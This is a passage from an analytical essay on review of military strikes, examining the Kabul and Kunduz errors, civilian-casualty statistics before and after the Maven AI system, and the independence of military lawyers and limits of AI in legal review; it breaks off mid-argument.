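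Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation. He concluded that those involved honestly believed they were stopping an attack, and he found no violation of law. He blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information so that it fits an existing belief. For example, the airport bomber had used a computer bag, so seeing men hand over a computer bag made the Corolla look more suspicious. Said explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* that the intelligence was probably sound, but that analysts connected it to the wrong house and car.

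Confirmation bias can make a long period of surveillance worse than a short one. McKenzie said that the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence had led to the decision to strike. Suppose that analysts start with odds of 1 to 10 that a car is carrying a bomb, and then see five ordinary events, such as someone loading jugs into the boot. If an aid worker is as likely to do these things as a bomber, the odds should not change. But if the analysts treat each event as 1.5 times likelier for a bomber, the odds become:

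$$\frac{1}{10} \times 1.5^{5} \approx 0.76$$

The observers' estimate of the probability of a bomb has risen from 9 per cent to 43 per cent, although they have learned nothing. Watching for another few hours would give them more ordinary events to misread.

McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", but in the same briefing he cited "extreme time pressure" and said there had been no time to study the driver's normal routine. Both statements could be true. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the aid organisation, and several days of observation might have shown that he often carried people and supplies between the same places. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that Said repeatedly warned against drawing wider conclusions from a strike carried out in so short a time. The Kabul strike is strong evidence that longer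 observation can fail when everyone is testing the same theory, but weaker evidence against a delay long enough to find out who the driver was.

Analysts recognised civilians much more quickly after the missile hit. Within minutes they reported that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children were dead, according to Central Command documents that Truthout describes. They may have had a clearer view by then, but they were also looking for different things. Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a better assessment of whether civilians are present. The teams operating the drones could pass context to the strike cell only through a chat system, which made it harder for observers to raise doubts.

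### Skipped checks in Kunduz

The 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, contrasts with the Kabul strike because the crew missed several normal checks. On 3 October, an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 rounds at a trauma centre run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Military investigators initially counted at least 30 dead. MSF later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff, and the Pentagon gave the same total in *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016). The attack did not involve AI targeting software, as American forces first used Maven in the field two years later.

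The crew took off 69 minutes early to support American special forces and their Afghan partners, who had been fighting in the city for days. It left without the usual briefing or current information about the area. A communications system failed on the way. The aircraft then moved away from the city to avoid a missile threat, and the distance made its sensors less precise. The coordinates that the ground team sent appeared to fall in an empty field, so the crew looked for a building nearby and found the hospital.

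United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes several chances to correct the crew's mistake of identifying a hospital as the target. The crew asked whether the large compound was the target, and the air controller on the ground said yes about 15 seconds later, although he could not see it. From a better position, a crew member entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, which was the real target. When the crew asked for a description, the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. This roughly matched the hospital too, and the crew went back to targeting it.

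The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing and saw nobody do anything hostile. Taking off early had shortened its preparation by about the same amount of time.

Checking the compound's coordinates against the no-strike list would probably have prevented the attack. The hospital had been on the list for almost a year, and MSF had sent its location to several headquarters that week. But the crew did not check the list, and it sent the coordinates to a higher command only seconds before opening fire, too late for anyone there to check them. The failed communications system made this harder, but the investigators noted that the crew still had voice radio.

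The check was also missing from the planning before the flight. Staff had completed an operational plan on 30 September and lawyers had reviewed it, but nobody had considered the no-strike list, and the planning process did not require them to. No specific plan covered the night of the attack. More time with a lawyer would have helped only if the lawyer had asked where the protected sites were.

The Kunduz strike is therefore much stronger evidence for more preparation time, or for a check that crews cannot skip, than for longer observation of the target. A rule requiring ten minutes of observation would have made no difference. According to CENTCOM (2016), the military responded by loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off so that crews would depend less on radio links. Sixteen service members also faced administrative or disciplinary action.

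The attack also shows that a warning given during a strike can achieve little without a fast way to stop the strike. MSF staff and United Nations officials began contacting military commands at 2:19 a.m., 11 minutes after the first shots. Those commands took almost 20 minutes to realise that the aircraft was firing at the hospital, and the firing stopped at 2:38.

### Planned and unplanned strikes

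We cannot tell from two disasters how often review succeeds. The clearest comparison between deliberate (planned) and dynamic (unplanned) targeting comes from the early years of the war in Afghanistan, long before AI decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch (2008) found that almost all the civilian deaths from American and NATO airstrikes there came in unplanned attacks, often when ground troops were in an emergency.

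Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes*, a chapter of the same report, found one planned airstrike that caused civilian casualties in 2007 and possibly one in 2006. No planned airstrike appeared to have done so in 2008, up to the report's publication in September. Civilian deaths from airstrikes nearly tripled from 2006 to 2007, so planned attacks can explain very little of the rise.

These are counts of harmful strikes, though, and calculating a rate would also require the total numbers of planned and unplanned strikes. If only a tenth of strikes were planned, they would probably account for fewer incidents even if they were no less likely to cause harm. The organisation's detailed evidence was also limited. It examined nine airstrikes, according to *Troops in Contact*, the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the research.

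Pentagon files on the later war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria are less favourable to planned strikes. Khan (2021) analysed them for The New York Times in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* and found that civilians were "frequently killed in airstrikes planned well in advance". The newspaper obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of possible civilian casualties between September 2014 and January 2018. American forces reportedly began using Maven in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, so almost none of these strikes could have involved it.

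The military judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, or about 16 per cent. Reports exist only for cases where the military identified possible harm or somebody alleged it, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all airstrikes that harmed civilians. It probably also understates the share of allegations that were true. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and they often dismissed reports because a short video showed no bodies. Khan's team visited about 100 sites and found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted.

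The two investigations may have reached different conclusions partly because the wars differed. Many strikes against Islamic State hit crowded cities such as Mosul, where a planner could study a house for days without seeing the families inside. Khan describes people sleeping through the day during Ramadan or sheltering from the heat while analysts recorded "no civilian presence". Harm from planned strikes may also be easier to miss, since friendly troops may not be nearby to see the result.

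The files also contain evidence for longer observation. Some strikes followed only seconds of video, which is too little to judge whether anyone is at home. But in more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the area after the weapon had been launched and were killed. An extra hour reviewing the target file would not have saved them. Khan suggests that a wider camera view or a second drone might have, but surveillance aircraft were in short supply.

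Larry Lewis, an analyst who worked closely with the US military, studied strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, also before Maven. He found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft, according to Common Dreams (2013). Drones can generally circle a target for much longer than fighter jets, so this result does not fit the expectation that longer observation makes strikes safer.

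The tenfold ratio does not show that watching for longer caused the harm, because commanders may have used drones for different kinds of target, such as individuals living among civilians. It also does not show how common casualties were. Rates of 10 per cent and 1 per cent would give the same ratio as rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

### Periods of stricter and looser approval

Rule changes offer another comparison, because the same force fights in the same country under different standards. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal tightened the rules for airstrikes in Afghanistan because he was troubled by the number of civilians the strikes killed. Kelly's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft* reports that his successor, David Petraeus, reversed the restrictions, and that by February 2011 American aircraft were flying about ten attack missions a day, nearly twice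 the previous year's rate.

The Trump administration loosened the rules again in 2017. Crawford (2020), in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, blames that decision for a large increase in civilian casualties. The number of civilians killed by international airstrikes rose by about 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. Crawford also concludes more broadly that casualties tend to fall when the United States tightens its rules and rise when it loosens them (quoted in The Diplomat, 2020). The US military called the analysis "one-sided" and said it relied on disputed data (Gul, 2020, *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*). The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these did.

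A 330 per cent increase means deaths rose to 4.3 times their earlier level. If the number of strikes had also risen to 4.3 times its earlier level, the average number of deaths per strike would not have changed. The rules would still have contributed to the deaths by allowing the extra strikes, but the increase would not be evidence that staff checked each target less carefully.

The same distinction matters for President Obama's tighter rules on drone strikes outside declared war zones. The lawyer Jameel Jaffer argued in 2016 that the rules had made a difference "only at the margins". *A more just drone war is within reach* (2022) objects that this judgement rests on total deaths instead of deaths per strike. The total is needed to judge whether a rule reduced civilian deaths, and the rate to judge whether it improved the checking of each target.

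The military's own review of civilian casualties in the campaign against Islamic State found that letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes was not a major factor in rising casualties, according to The Cipher Brief. If correct, this weakens the case for sending more decisions up the chain of command. But Khan reports that almost all of Lewis's findings were cut from a 2018 study that appears to be the same review. The published conclusion deserves limited weight until the underlying data are public.

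None of these changes affected only review time. Rules of engagement also determine which targets a force may attack and how much risk to civilians it may accept. A rule that requires near certainty will usually make staff spend longer on each target, but it also makes them reject more targets, which may save more lives than the extra time does.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The only public before-and-after comparison involving AI comes from Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars records to compare the two years before Maven's computer-vision tools arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026 and Airwars published it as *Maven's dawn*.

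| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, but most of the additional deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from the higher rate.

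Those 19 deaths are too few to establish that strikes became more dangerous. One strike that killed 20 people would account for the whole difference in the rate, and some strikes kill more. The Pentagon has accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A single very deadly strike has less effect on the share of strikes that harmed civilians, but the rise in that share, from about 9 of 64 strikes to a little over 30 of 153, could also easily be due to chance.

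The counts are disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars put the civilian death toll in Somalia since 2007 at 71 to 139, while the US military admitted to two. The newer figures give at least 104 deaths in four of those years alone, so Airwars must have raised its minimum since 2020. Later research could change the comparison again, particularly if it adds more deaths to one period than to the other.

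Even with perfect counts, the comparison could not isolate Maven's effect, because the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those standards and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Shabibi also mentions greater use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI.

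The comparison is also less reliable because strikes surged from April 2017, so the last eight months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. Comparing those eight months with the period after Maven arrived would be fairer, but those months would contain few strikes, and the military may have made other changes too.

Shabibi is right that there is no evidence here that Maven reduced harm to civilians, but there is also no proof that it increased harm. The Pentagon has not said which of the 153 strikes involved Maven, or whether staff spent less time on each target after Maven was introduced, so the figures cannot be used to test the effect of a shorter review.

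One later strike did follow a known AI detection. During the 2019 raid in Syria in which Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, died, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends were driving home from work. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake, and it never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in identifying who was inside.

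### Why fast and slow strikes are hard to compare

A force hurries its review when troops are under fire or a target is about to move, and those strikes would probably be more dangerous for civilians even if reviewers had as much time as they do for planned strikes. Planned targets are more often fixed places that analysts already know well. The two groups of strikes therefore differ before anyone reviews a target, which statisticians call a selection problem.

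Differences in where strikes take place can badly distort a comparison of fast and slow review. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 fast strikes and 1,000 slow ones. Fast strikes kill civilians 2 per cent of the time at isolated sites and 20 per cent of the time in towns.

| True effect of slow review | Fast strikes in towns | Slow strikes in towns | Fast strikes that kill civilians | Slow strikes that kill civilians |
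|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 100 | 164 | 38 |
| Halves the risk | 100 | 800 | 38 | 82 |

In the first row, slow review has no effect, but it seems to prevent three-quarters of harmful strikes because most of the strikes reviewed slowly are at isolated sites. In the second row, slow review halves the risk everywhere, but it seems to double the risk because commanders reserve slow review for strikes in towns.

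Afghanistan in 2006–2008 may have been closer to the first row, since hurried strikes often supported troops fighting near villages. The war against Islamic State may have been closer to the second, since planners took more time over targets in dense cities. Lewis told Khan that the military develops more precise weapons but "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians". Instead, he said, it makes attacks that it could not have made before. A longer review could have the same effect if it made commanders willing to approve targets they would otherwise have avoided.

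Even a complete list of strikes would leave out those that reviewers rejected, which are the clearest successes of careful review. If a reviewer notices a playground and removes a building from a target list, nobody dies and there is usually no public inquiry. The strikes in Kabul, Kunduz and Minab are well known because review failed. Estimates based only on completed strikes would therefore tend to understate how many deaths review prevents.

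Armed forces could study this question much better with their own records. They could log every proposed target, including rejected ones, with its type, surroundings, the urgency of the strike and the minutes each reviewer spent on it. Analysts could then compare similar targets that received different amounts of review time for reasons unrelated to their danger, such as how many other files arrived that day.

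Outsiders now have less information than they did during the period Shabibi studied. According to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia so far in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

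## What can a legal reviewer catch, and does independence matter?

A military lawyer can often spot a missing check, a breach of the rules of engagement, or a plan that would kill too many civilians for what it would achieve. Lawyers are much less likely to notice that analysts have picked the wrong building, because they usually rely on the same intelligence file as everyone else. Independence can make it easier for a lawyer to object, and may come with the power to stop a strike, but it doesn't make the intelligence in the file more accurate.

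### What the lawyer sees and asks

If a lawyer reviewed the plan to strike the community centre in the Airwars story, the file would probably contain satellite pictures of the trucks, a summary of the intelligence, a collateral damage estimate and a proposed weapon. The lawyer would ask what the enemy keeps in the building, how the analysts know, and when anyone last checked. The lawyer would also ask who lives nearby, whether a smaller bomb or a night attack would endanger fewer of them, and whether this commander has the authority to approve the strike.

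Much of what outsiders know about the legal review of strikes comes from Craig Jones, a geographer who did more than 50 interviews with American and Israeli military lawyers. *The War Lawyers* (Jones, 2020) describes legal advice as a routine part of planned strikes at the American air operations centre in Qatar. Urgent strikes leave much less time to think. According to Jones (2021), commanders call lawyers into operations rooms in the middle of the night and want a quick answer, with no real time for a second opinion.

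The Israeli procedure for planned air strikes is more formal. Schmitt and Merriam, who had both worked as American military lawyers, describe it in *The Tyranny of Context* (2015). On two research trips, the Israeli military showed them an operations centre and let them interview commanders and lawyers. Their study examined the system in the abstract and did not assess any particular attack, so it is mainly evidence of how Israeli officers said the system worked.

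Lawyers from the military's international law department went through a detailed checklist for each planned target and gave one of three verdicts. "Approved" meant that the target was a military objective, which the force could attack if it took precautions and kept civilian harm proportionate. "Not Approved" meant the evidence was too weak to treat the place as a military objective, or any attack would cause excessive civilian harm. "Conditional" meant an attack would be lawful only under certain conditions, such as bombing a bridge at night, when civilians were not crossing it.

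A conditional verdict lets a lawyer change a plan without rejecting it. For the community centre, a lawyer might allow a strike only after ten at night and only if a drone had seen nobody enter for an hour. Somebody has to check these conditions before firing. In the Israeli procedure, staff verified the target again before an attack, and if significant new intelligence arrived, the case went back to everyone involved, including the lawyer.

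### Which errors can a lawyer catch?

Lawyers are better placed to catch some of the four kinds of error than others.

| Error | What could alert a lawyer | What a lawyer would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or person | Weak or uncorroborated evidence | A consistent file that is wrong |
| Outdated information | An old image date or an unresolved alert | An old label with no date on it |
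| Too few civilians in the estimate | A daytime estimate for a night attack | A family that no sensor has seen |
| Change after approval | No plan for a last look or for calling off the strike | A bus that stops outside a minute before impact |

In every row, the lawyer notices a weakness in the checking, and somebody else has to find the facts. For example, a file might cite three reports that rockets are in the community centre. A lawyer who asks where the reports came from may learn that all three rest on one informant. The lawyer still doesn't know whether the rockets are there, but can now ask for another source.

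This is a serious limit if the Joint Chiefs of Staff were right that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, because lawyers are badly placed to detect it. Lawyers can even fail to notice that a check is missing, as they did when they reviewed the operational plan for Kunduz.

Lawyers can also be drawn into guessing about facts. *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024) recounts a case from the early 2000s, when Israeli commanders asked Daniel Reisner, a senior military lawyer, whether they could attack people thought to be interrogating an Israeli informant. The commanders did not know who was in the buildings next door. Reisner told them that he only gave advice and that the decision was theirs. He then noted that there was no washing on the lines and reasoned that, because families dry clothes outdoors in summer, the buildings were probably empty. In effect,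 he approved the attack. But the lines could have been bare because it wasn't washing day, and his legal training gave him no special ability to tell.

Lawyers can make better use of their position by asking what the staff could still find out. In 1991, two American bombs killed at least 408 civilians in the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which the US had mistaken for a military command centre based on satellite data. Jones later asked people involved whether another 24 hours of surveillance, or someone on the ground, would have revealed who was going in and out. A lawyer could ask that before an attack, and the question would have legal force because of the duty to take feasible precautions.

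Legal review matters most when the facts are right but the plan is unlawful. Suppose analysts correctly report that the community centre holds 20 old rifles and that 15 civilians sleep there. None of the four errors has occurred, but killing the civilians to destroy the rifles would probably be disproportionate. The lawyer's job is to ask whether the military advantage justifies the deaths.

### Do lawyers change what commanders do?

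The available evidence is mainly interviews and official descriptions, and none of it measures civilian deaths. Jones recorded what lawyers and commanders thought about their roles. Schmitt and Merriam described a system in which lawyers could reject targets, but did not count how often that happened. Neither study can be used to estimate how many people would have died without the lawyers.

The interviews suggest that lawyers influence commanders. One lawyer told Jones that his advice had an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate or depart from their intuition. Others said that commanders who disliked their advice told them to "stay in their lane". Both accounts could easily be true of the same system, since a lawyer's influence depends on the commander.

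Supporters argue that commanders make better decisions when they have to explain them to someone trained to find weaknesses in their reasoning. A commander who wants to bomb a house must state the military advantage, which makes a vague answer harder to hide. Decisions could improve even before the lawyer sees a file, because staff who expect to be asked about the date of an image have a reason to check it first. This is plausible, but a count of rejected targets would not show it.

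Critics fear that legal approval makes killing easier. US military lawyers began teaching "operational law" around 1980, partly because many commanders blamed legal limits for the defeat in Vietnam. According to Levin and Jones, these lawyers presented the law as a source of permission as well as restraint. Jones worries that soldiers may treat "this is lawful" as though it meant "this is right", though he does not think that individual lawyers are acting in bad faith. An essay in Just Security similarly argues that involving lawyers lets combatants stop thinking about human rights for themselves.

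Jones also found confusion over who was responsible. Military lawyers told him that they only advised and that the commander decided. But when he asked ten American commanders who was responsible for a targeting operation, eight said the lawyer and two said they shared the responsibility. Ten people are too few to represent the armed forces, but if the attitude is common, a commander may examine a target less carefully because a lawyer will review it, while the lawyer assumes the commander has already judged the facts.

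Even if lawyers make each strike safer, they could increase total civilian deaths by making commanders willing to attack more often. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes without legal review and 10 per cent of them kill civilians. If legal review lowers the rate to 8 per cent but the force carries out 150 strikes, the number that kill civilians rises from 10 to 12. The reverse is also possible, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which is more common.

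Other critics think lawyers restrain commanders too much. Commanders bear the legal responsibility for attacks and may lose an opportunity while they wait for advice. ProPublica reports that opponents of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme raised a similar objection, saying that existing law and procedures already protected civilians and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect". The harm done by a delay depends on the target. If the target is a fixed building and its file is incomplete, the law often requires a delay.

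Armed forces could measure how much legal review changes their strikes by comparing each plan before and after review. If lawyers changed the weapon, time or target in one case in five, that would be evidence that they influence strikes, though not that they save lives. If they changed only one in a thousand, either the planning was already excellent or the review had become a formality. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to publish such figures.

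### What independence adds

A lawyer prevents an unlawful or mistaken strike only by noticing the problem, raising it and getting someone to act on it. The chance of all three is:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{raised}) \times P(\text{heeded})$$

The second factor is the chance that a lawyer who notices a problem objects to it, and the third is the chance that the objection stops the strike. Independence mainly raises these two chances. Suppose a lawyer on the commander's staff notices 30 per cent of bad plans, objects to 70 per cent of those, and persuades the commander 70 per cent of the time. That lawyer would stop about 15 per cent of bad plans. An independent lawyer with a veto who notices just as many and objects to 95 per cent of them would stop about 29 per cent.

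The advantage disappears if independence halves the share of bad plans the lawyer notices, for example because staff stop sharing their doubts with an outsider. The independent lawyer then stops only about 14 per cent of bad plans. A staff lawyer who noticed 60 per cent of them, perhaps because every file showed image dates and unresolved alerts, would stop about 29 per cent without a veto. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better files could matter as much as a new chain of command.

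Schmitt and Merriam argue for keeping military lawyers close to the commanders they advise. American lawyers usually belong to the unit that conducts or oversees the strikes, and commanders treat them as members of the team. In the two men's experience, this makes commanders more open with their lawyers and more willing to see the law as useful. Schmitt and Merriam acknowledge the risk that a lawyer will tell the commander "what he wants to hear". Both made their careers in the American system, which may make them more alert to its strengths.

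| Reviewer | Access to secrets | Power to stop a strike | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser under the commander | Usually full, often in the same room | None, but can persuade the commander or consult senior lawyers | Seconds to minutes in urgent cases |
| Separate legal chain | Usually full if lawyers work beside the planners | Can be binding, as in Israel | Little if everyone agrees, longer if a dispute goes up the chain |
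| Second lawyer at a higher command | Usually full, but at a distance | Through the higher commander, unless the rules give a veto | Minutes to hours |
| Civilian or external body | Good for cleared officials, often limited for courts | Varies, and may cover a whole operation or tactic | Hours to months |

The delays in the table are estimates based on where each reviewer works, because armed forces do not appear to publish the real figures.

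A second lawyer at a higher command can help a junior lawyer who is reluctant to confront a general. American judge advocates (JAGs), the military's uniformed lawyers, already consult colleagues at higher headquarters when an order is doubtful (Maurer, 2025, *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*). But the second lawyer may see only the first lawyer's summary, and will then repeat any factual mistake in it. The higher commander may also want the strike more than the lower one does.

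Civilian review works better for whole operations than for single targets. A group of senior lawyers from the White House, Pentagon, State Department and other agencies has traditionally examined the legal basis for many American operations in advance, according to Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, written by two former government lawyers. These officials can see secret intelligence, but they serve the president who wants the operation. A court is more independent but much slower. Israel's Supreme Court has considered some complaints during fighting, and it banned the army from using neighbours to warn people whose homes soldiers were about to raid, but it could not review hundreds of air targets a day.

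### How independent are Israel's military lawyers?

Israel has the best-documented separate legal chain. Its head, the Military Advocate General, is a general on the General Staff but is subject only to the law on professional matters. According to the IDF's *About the MAG Corps*, the Military Advocate General's professional decisions bind every unit. Lawyers who advise on strikes report to more senior lawyers, who also assess their work. Schmitt and Merriam explain that a commander who disagrees with a lawyer can take the dispute higher, but the Military Advocate General has the final word, subject to the civilian attorney general.

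This comes close to independent legal review with a veto, but in 2015 Israel placed no lawyers in the cells that directed attacks for ground forces, where decisions were fast and the facts often unclear. Schmitt and Merriam found this curious because they thought lawyers would be at least as useful there as in planned air targeting.

Lawyers with a veto can also be persuaded not to use it. *Consent and advise*, an article on the website of the advocacy group If Americans Knew, describes a proposal by Israeli military intelligence to bomb a large group of policemen in Gaza. The international-law lawyers at first objected that the attack might be unlawful. Although they had a separate chain of command, operational staff pressed them for several months, and they eventually authorised the strike. The staff may have produced better evidence that the policemen were lawful targets, or they may have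 worn the lawyers down.

The number of lawyers may have limited legal review less than the pace of the Gaza war would lead one to expect. Schmitt and Merriam write that Israel's military legal corps had about 1,000 lawyers, including reservists, and that several dozen of them advised on targeting in wartime. If 36 of them each worked a twelve-hour shift and shared 450 targets a day, about the Israeli average in October 2023, they would have had 58 minutes for each target. Lawyers could therefore have averaged a long time per target even if an intelligence officer spent only seconds on some names. Israel does not appear to have published how many of those targets a lawyer reviewed, or whether the lawyers could see which ones came from Lavender or Gospel.

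Israel's defence minister appoints the Military Advocate General, the military's top lawyer, on the recommendation of the military chief of staff, so the post still depends on people who run the war. In 2013, a commission of inquiry recommended that a professional committee propose the candidate instead. Ministers adopted a weaker change in 2016 that would have required the attorney general's consent, but parliament never completed the necessary law, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The 'Sde Teiman' Video Leak Affair*.

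That system came under severe strain in October 2025, when the Military Advocate General, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned and admitted releasing a video that allegedly showed soldiers abusing a Palestinian detainee. Police were investigating whether she and other military lawyers had covered up the source of the leak and misled the Supreme Court. Her deputy had led the earlier internal inquiry, which said it could not find the source. The case did not concern air strikes, but it is a strong argument for having someone outside the military legal chain oversee it.

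Targeting in Israel involves a related conflict of interest. The Military Advocate General's lawyers can approve a strike, and the Military Advocate General later decides whether to open a criminal investigation into it. The lawyers who advise on strikes and those who handle investigations work in separate branches, but both report to the Military Advocate General. An investigation that found the strike unlawful could also expose bad advice from the Military Advocate General's own corps.

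### Changes to the American legal corps

American law forbids anyone in the Pentagon to interfere with the independent advice of military lawyers. Congress strengthened this protection after officials ignored military lawyers' objections to the harsh interrogation of prisoners in the early 2000s. But the law does less to protect the lawyers from being removed from their jobs.

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, though some accounts count three firings. Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything". The Army's top lawyer, Joseph Berger, had reportedly raised concerns about the legality of some of the administration's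 policies, and The Independent reports that officials either ignored him or told him to "stop meddling". The Air Force post was still vacant nine months later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*.

These officers did not review individual strikes, so their removal provides little direct evidence about mistaken targets. Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, thinks the larger danger is that thousands of junior lawyers will become less willing to point out legal risks. His prediction is reasonable but hard to test, because a lawyer who keeps quiet usually leaves no record. He also points out that no statute requires lawyers at operational headquarters, so a defense secretary could remove them by administrative order.

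In March 2026, Hegseth ordered a review of how the services divide work between military and civilian lawyers. The order, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), keeps uniformed lawyers responsible for military operations and the law of war, and requires the services to preserve the independence that Congress gave to their top lawyers. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) reported that military lawyers feared the review would weaken legal oversight, but the order's terms are less alarming than that fear suggests.

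Hegseth also ordered that lawyers' rating chains reflect senior legal officials' control over the lawyers' legal work. If the services apply this to whoever appraises lawyers on commanders' staffs, those lawyers could become more independent of their commanders. They would also depend more on top lawyers whom the defense secretary can remove.

The results were due within 45 days, but Just Security later noted that the deadline had passed without publication. In May, Hegseth created a standing panel to review the entire military legal system. He wrote that it was "not about diminishing the essential role" of the lawyers. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, described it as an attempt to take oversight away from Congress, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026). Lepper also said serving lawyers had told him nobody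 was asking for their views on the legal opinions behind the war with Iran. This account is second-hand and concerns the legality of the war rather than the review of particular targets.

The Pentagon has also lent out roughly 600 of its lawyers to work as immigration judges and federal prosecutors, according to *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026). *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has backed a provision that would order Congress's audit office to examine the effect on morale and readiness.

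It is unclear how many of the 600 had targeting experience, but a headquarters would need far fewer lawyers than that to review even a very large campaign. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 14 lawyers. The lawyers would have to be specialists, though, and they would have to be posted to the right headquarters before the war started.

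### What happened when a lawyer objected to the boat strikes

The American attacks on suspected drug boats, which began in September 2025, are a more direct test of what an objection can achieve, although they are not known to have involved AI targeting. The attacks had killed at least 105 people by late December, according to The Intercept (2025).

Colonel Paul Meagher, the senior lawyer at US Southern Command, reportedly warned in August, before the first attack, that killing people on the boats could amount to extrajudicial killing. NBC News reported this, citing six sources, and Common Dreams and other outlets repeated it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, overruled him, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ overrules lawyer who warned boat strikes could 'legally expose' military*. The Pentagon's chief spokesman denied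 that any lawyer at the Pentagon or Southern Command had objected, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Overruled SOUTHCOM JAG on Boat Strike Legality as Pentagon Denies Objections*.

If NBC's sources are right, the lawyer noticed the problem and raised it, but nobody with power over the campaign listened to him. Making him independent of his commander would not have changed that, because the decision came from above them both. A February 2025 executive order makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Under that order, an American legal chain modelled on Israel's could stop a colonel's unlawful plan but probably not one ordered by the president.

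A retired Air Force lawyer defended the limited role of military lawyers in the campaign, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that deciding whom to treat as a terrorist was a policy question for the administration and that military lawyers would have little input. That fairly describes the usual division of work. But if senior officials have wrongly decided that a whole group of people are lawful targets, a lawyer who checks each strike against that decision will approve them all.

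The first attack also shows why a lawyer's presence proves little unless we know whether the lawyer objected, approved or said nothing. After the initial strike on 2 September, Admiral Frank Bradley authorised another that killed two survivors. Fox News' *Did a military lawyer witness the Venezuela 'double tap' boat strike?* cites an ABC News report that a military lawyer was present when he authorised it.

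### Can AI do part of the legal review?

There is little public evidence that armed forces use AI for the legal review of individual strikes. The closest known examples are tools that support such review, such as the assistant that sped up checks on the civilian environment in an Army exercise and the feature Palantir added to Maven to look for reasons to disqualify a target.

Software could probably do some of the lawyer's work well, such as comparing coordinates with the no-strike list, finding images that are too old, and flagging files with no second source. These tasks are searches for something missing or inconsistent, and a computer can check the 1,000th file as thoroughly as the first. Deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive is different because there is no agreed answer for the software to look up.

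Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) argues that AI must never be the "final legal arbiter" of an attack. Under its proposed tests, a person must be able to explain why the system recommended the target, have enough time for a real legal assessment, and be free to reject the recommendation. If software wrote a legal opinion for every target and one lawyer had to sign 1,000 of them in a shift, the lawyer would have 43 seconds for each. The time test would be hard to meet because the lawyer would be approving the software's opinions without forming their own.

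The more serious danger is that one system both proposes a target and clears it. If it relies on the same data and assumptions for both jobs, it may make the same mistake twice. Let *s* be the share of the original errors that the second check is bound to repeat, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that it misses anyway. The share that gets through is:

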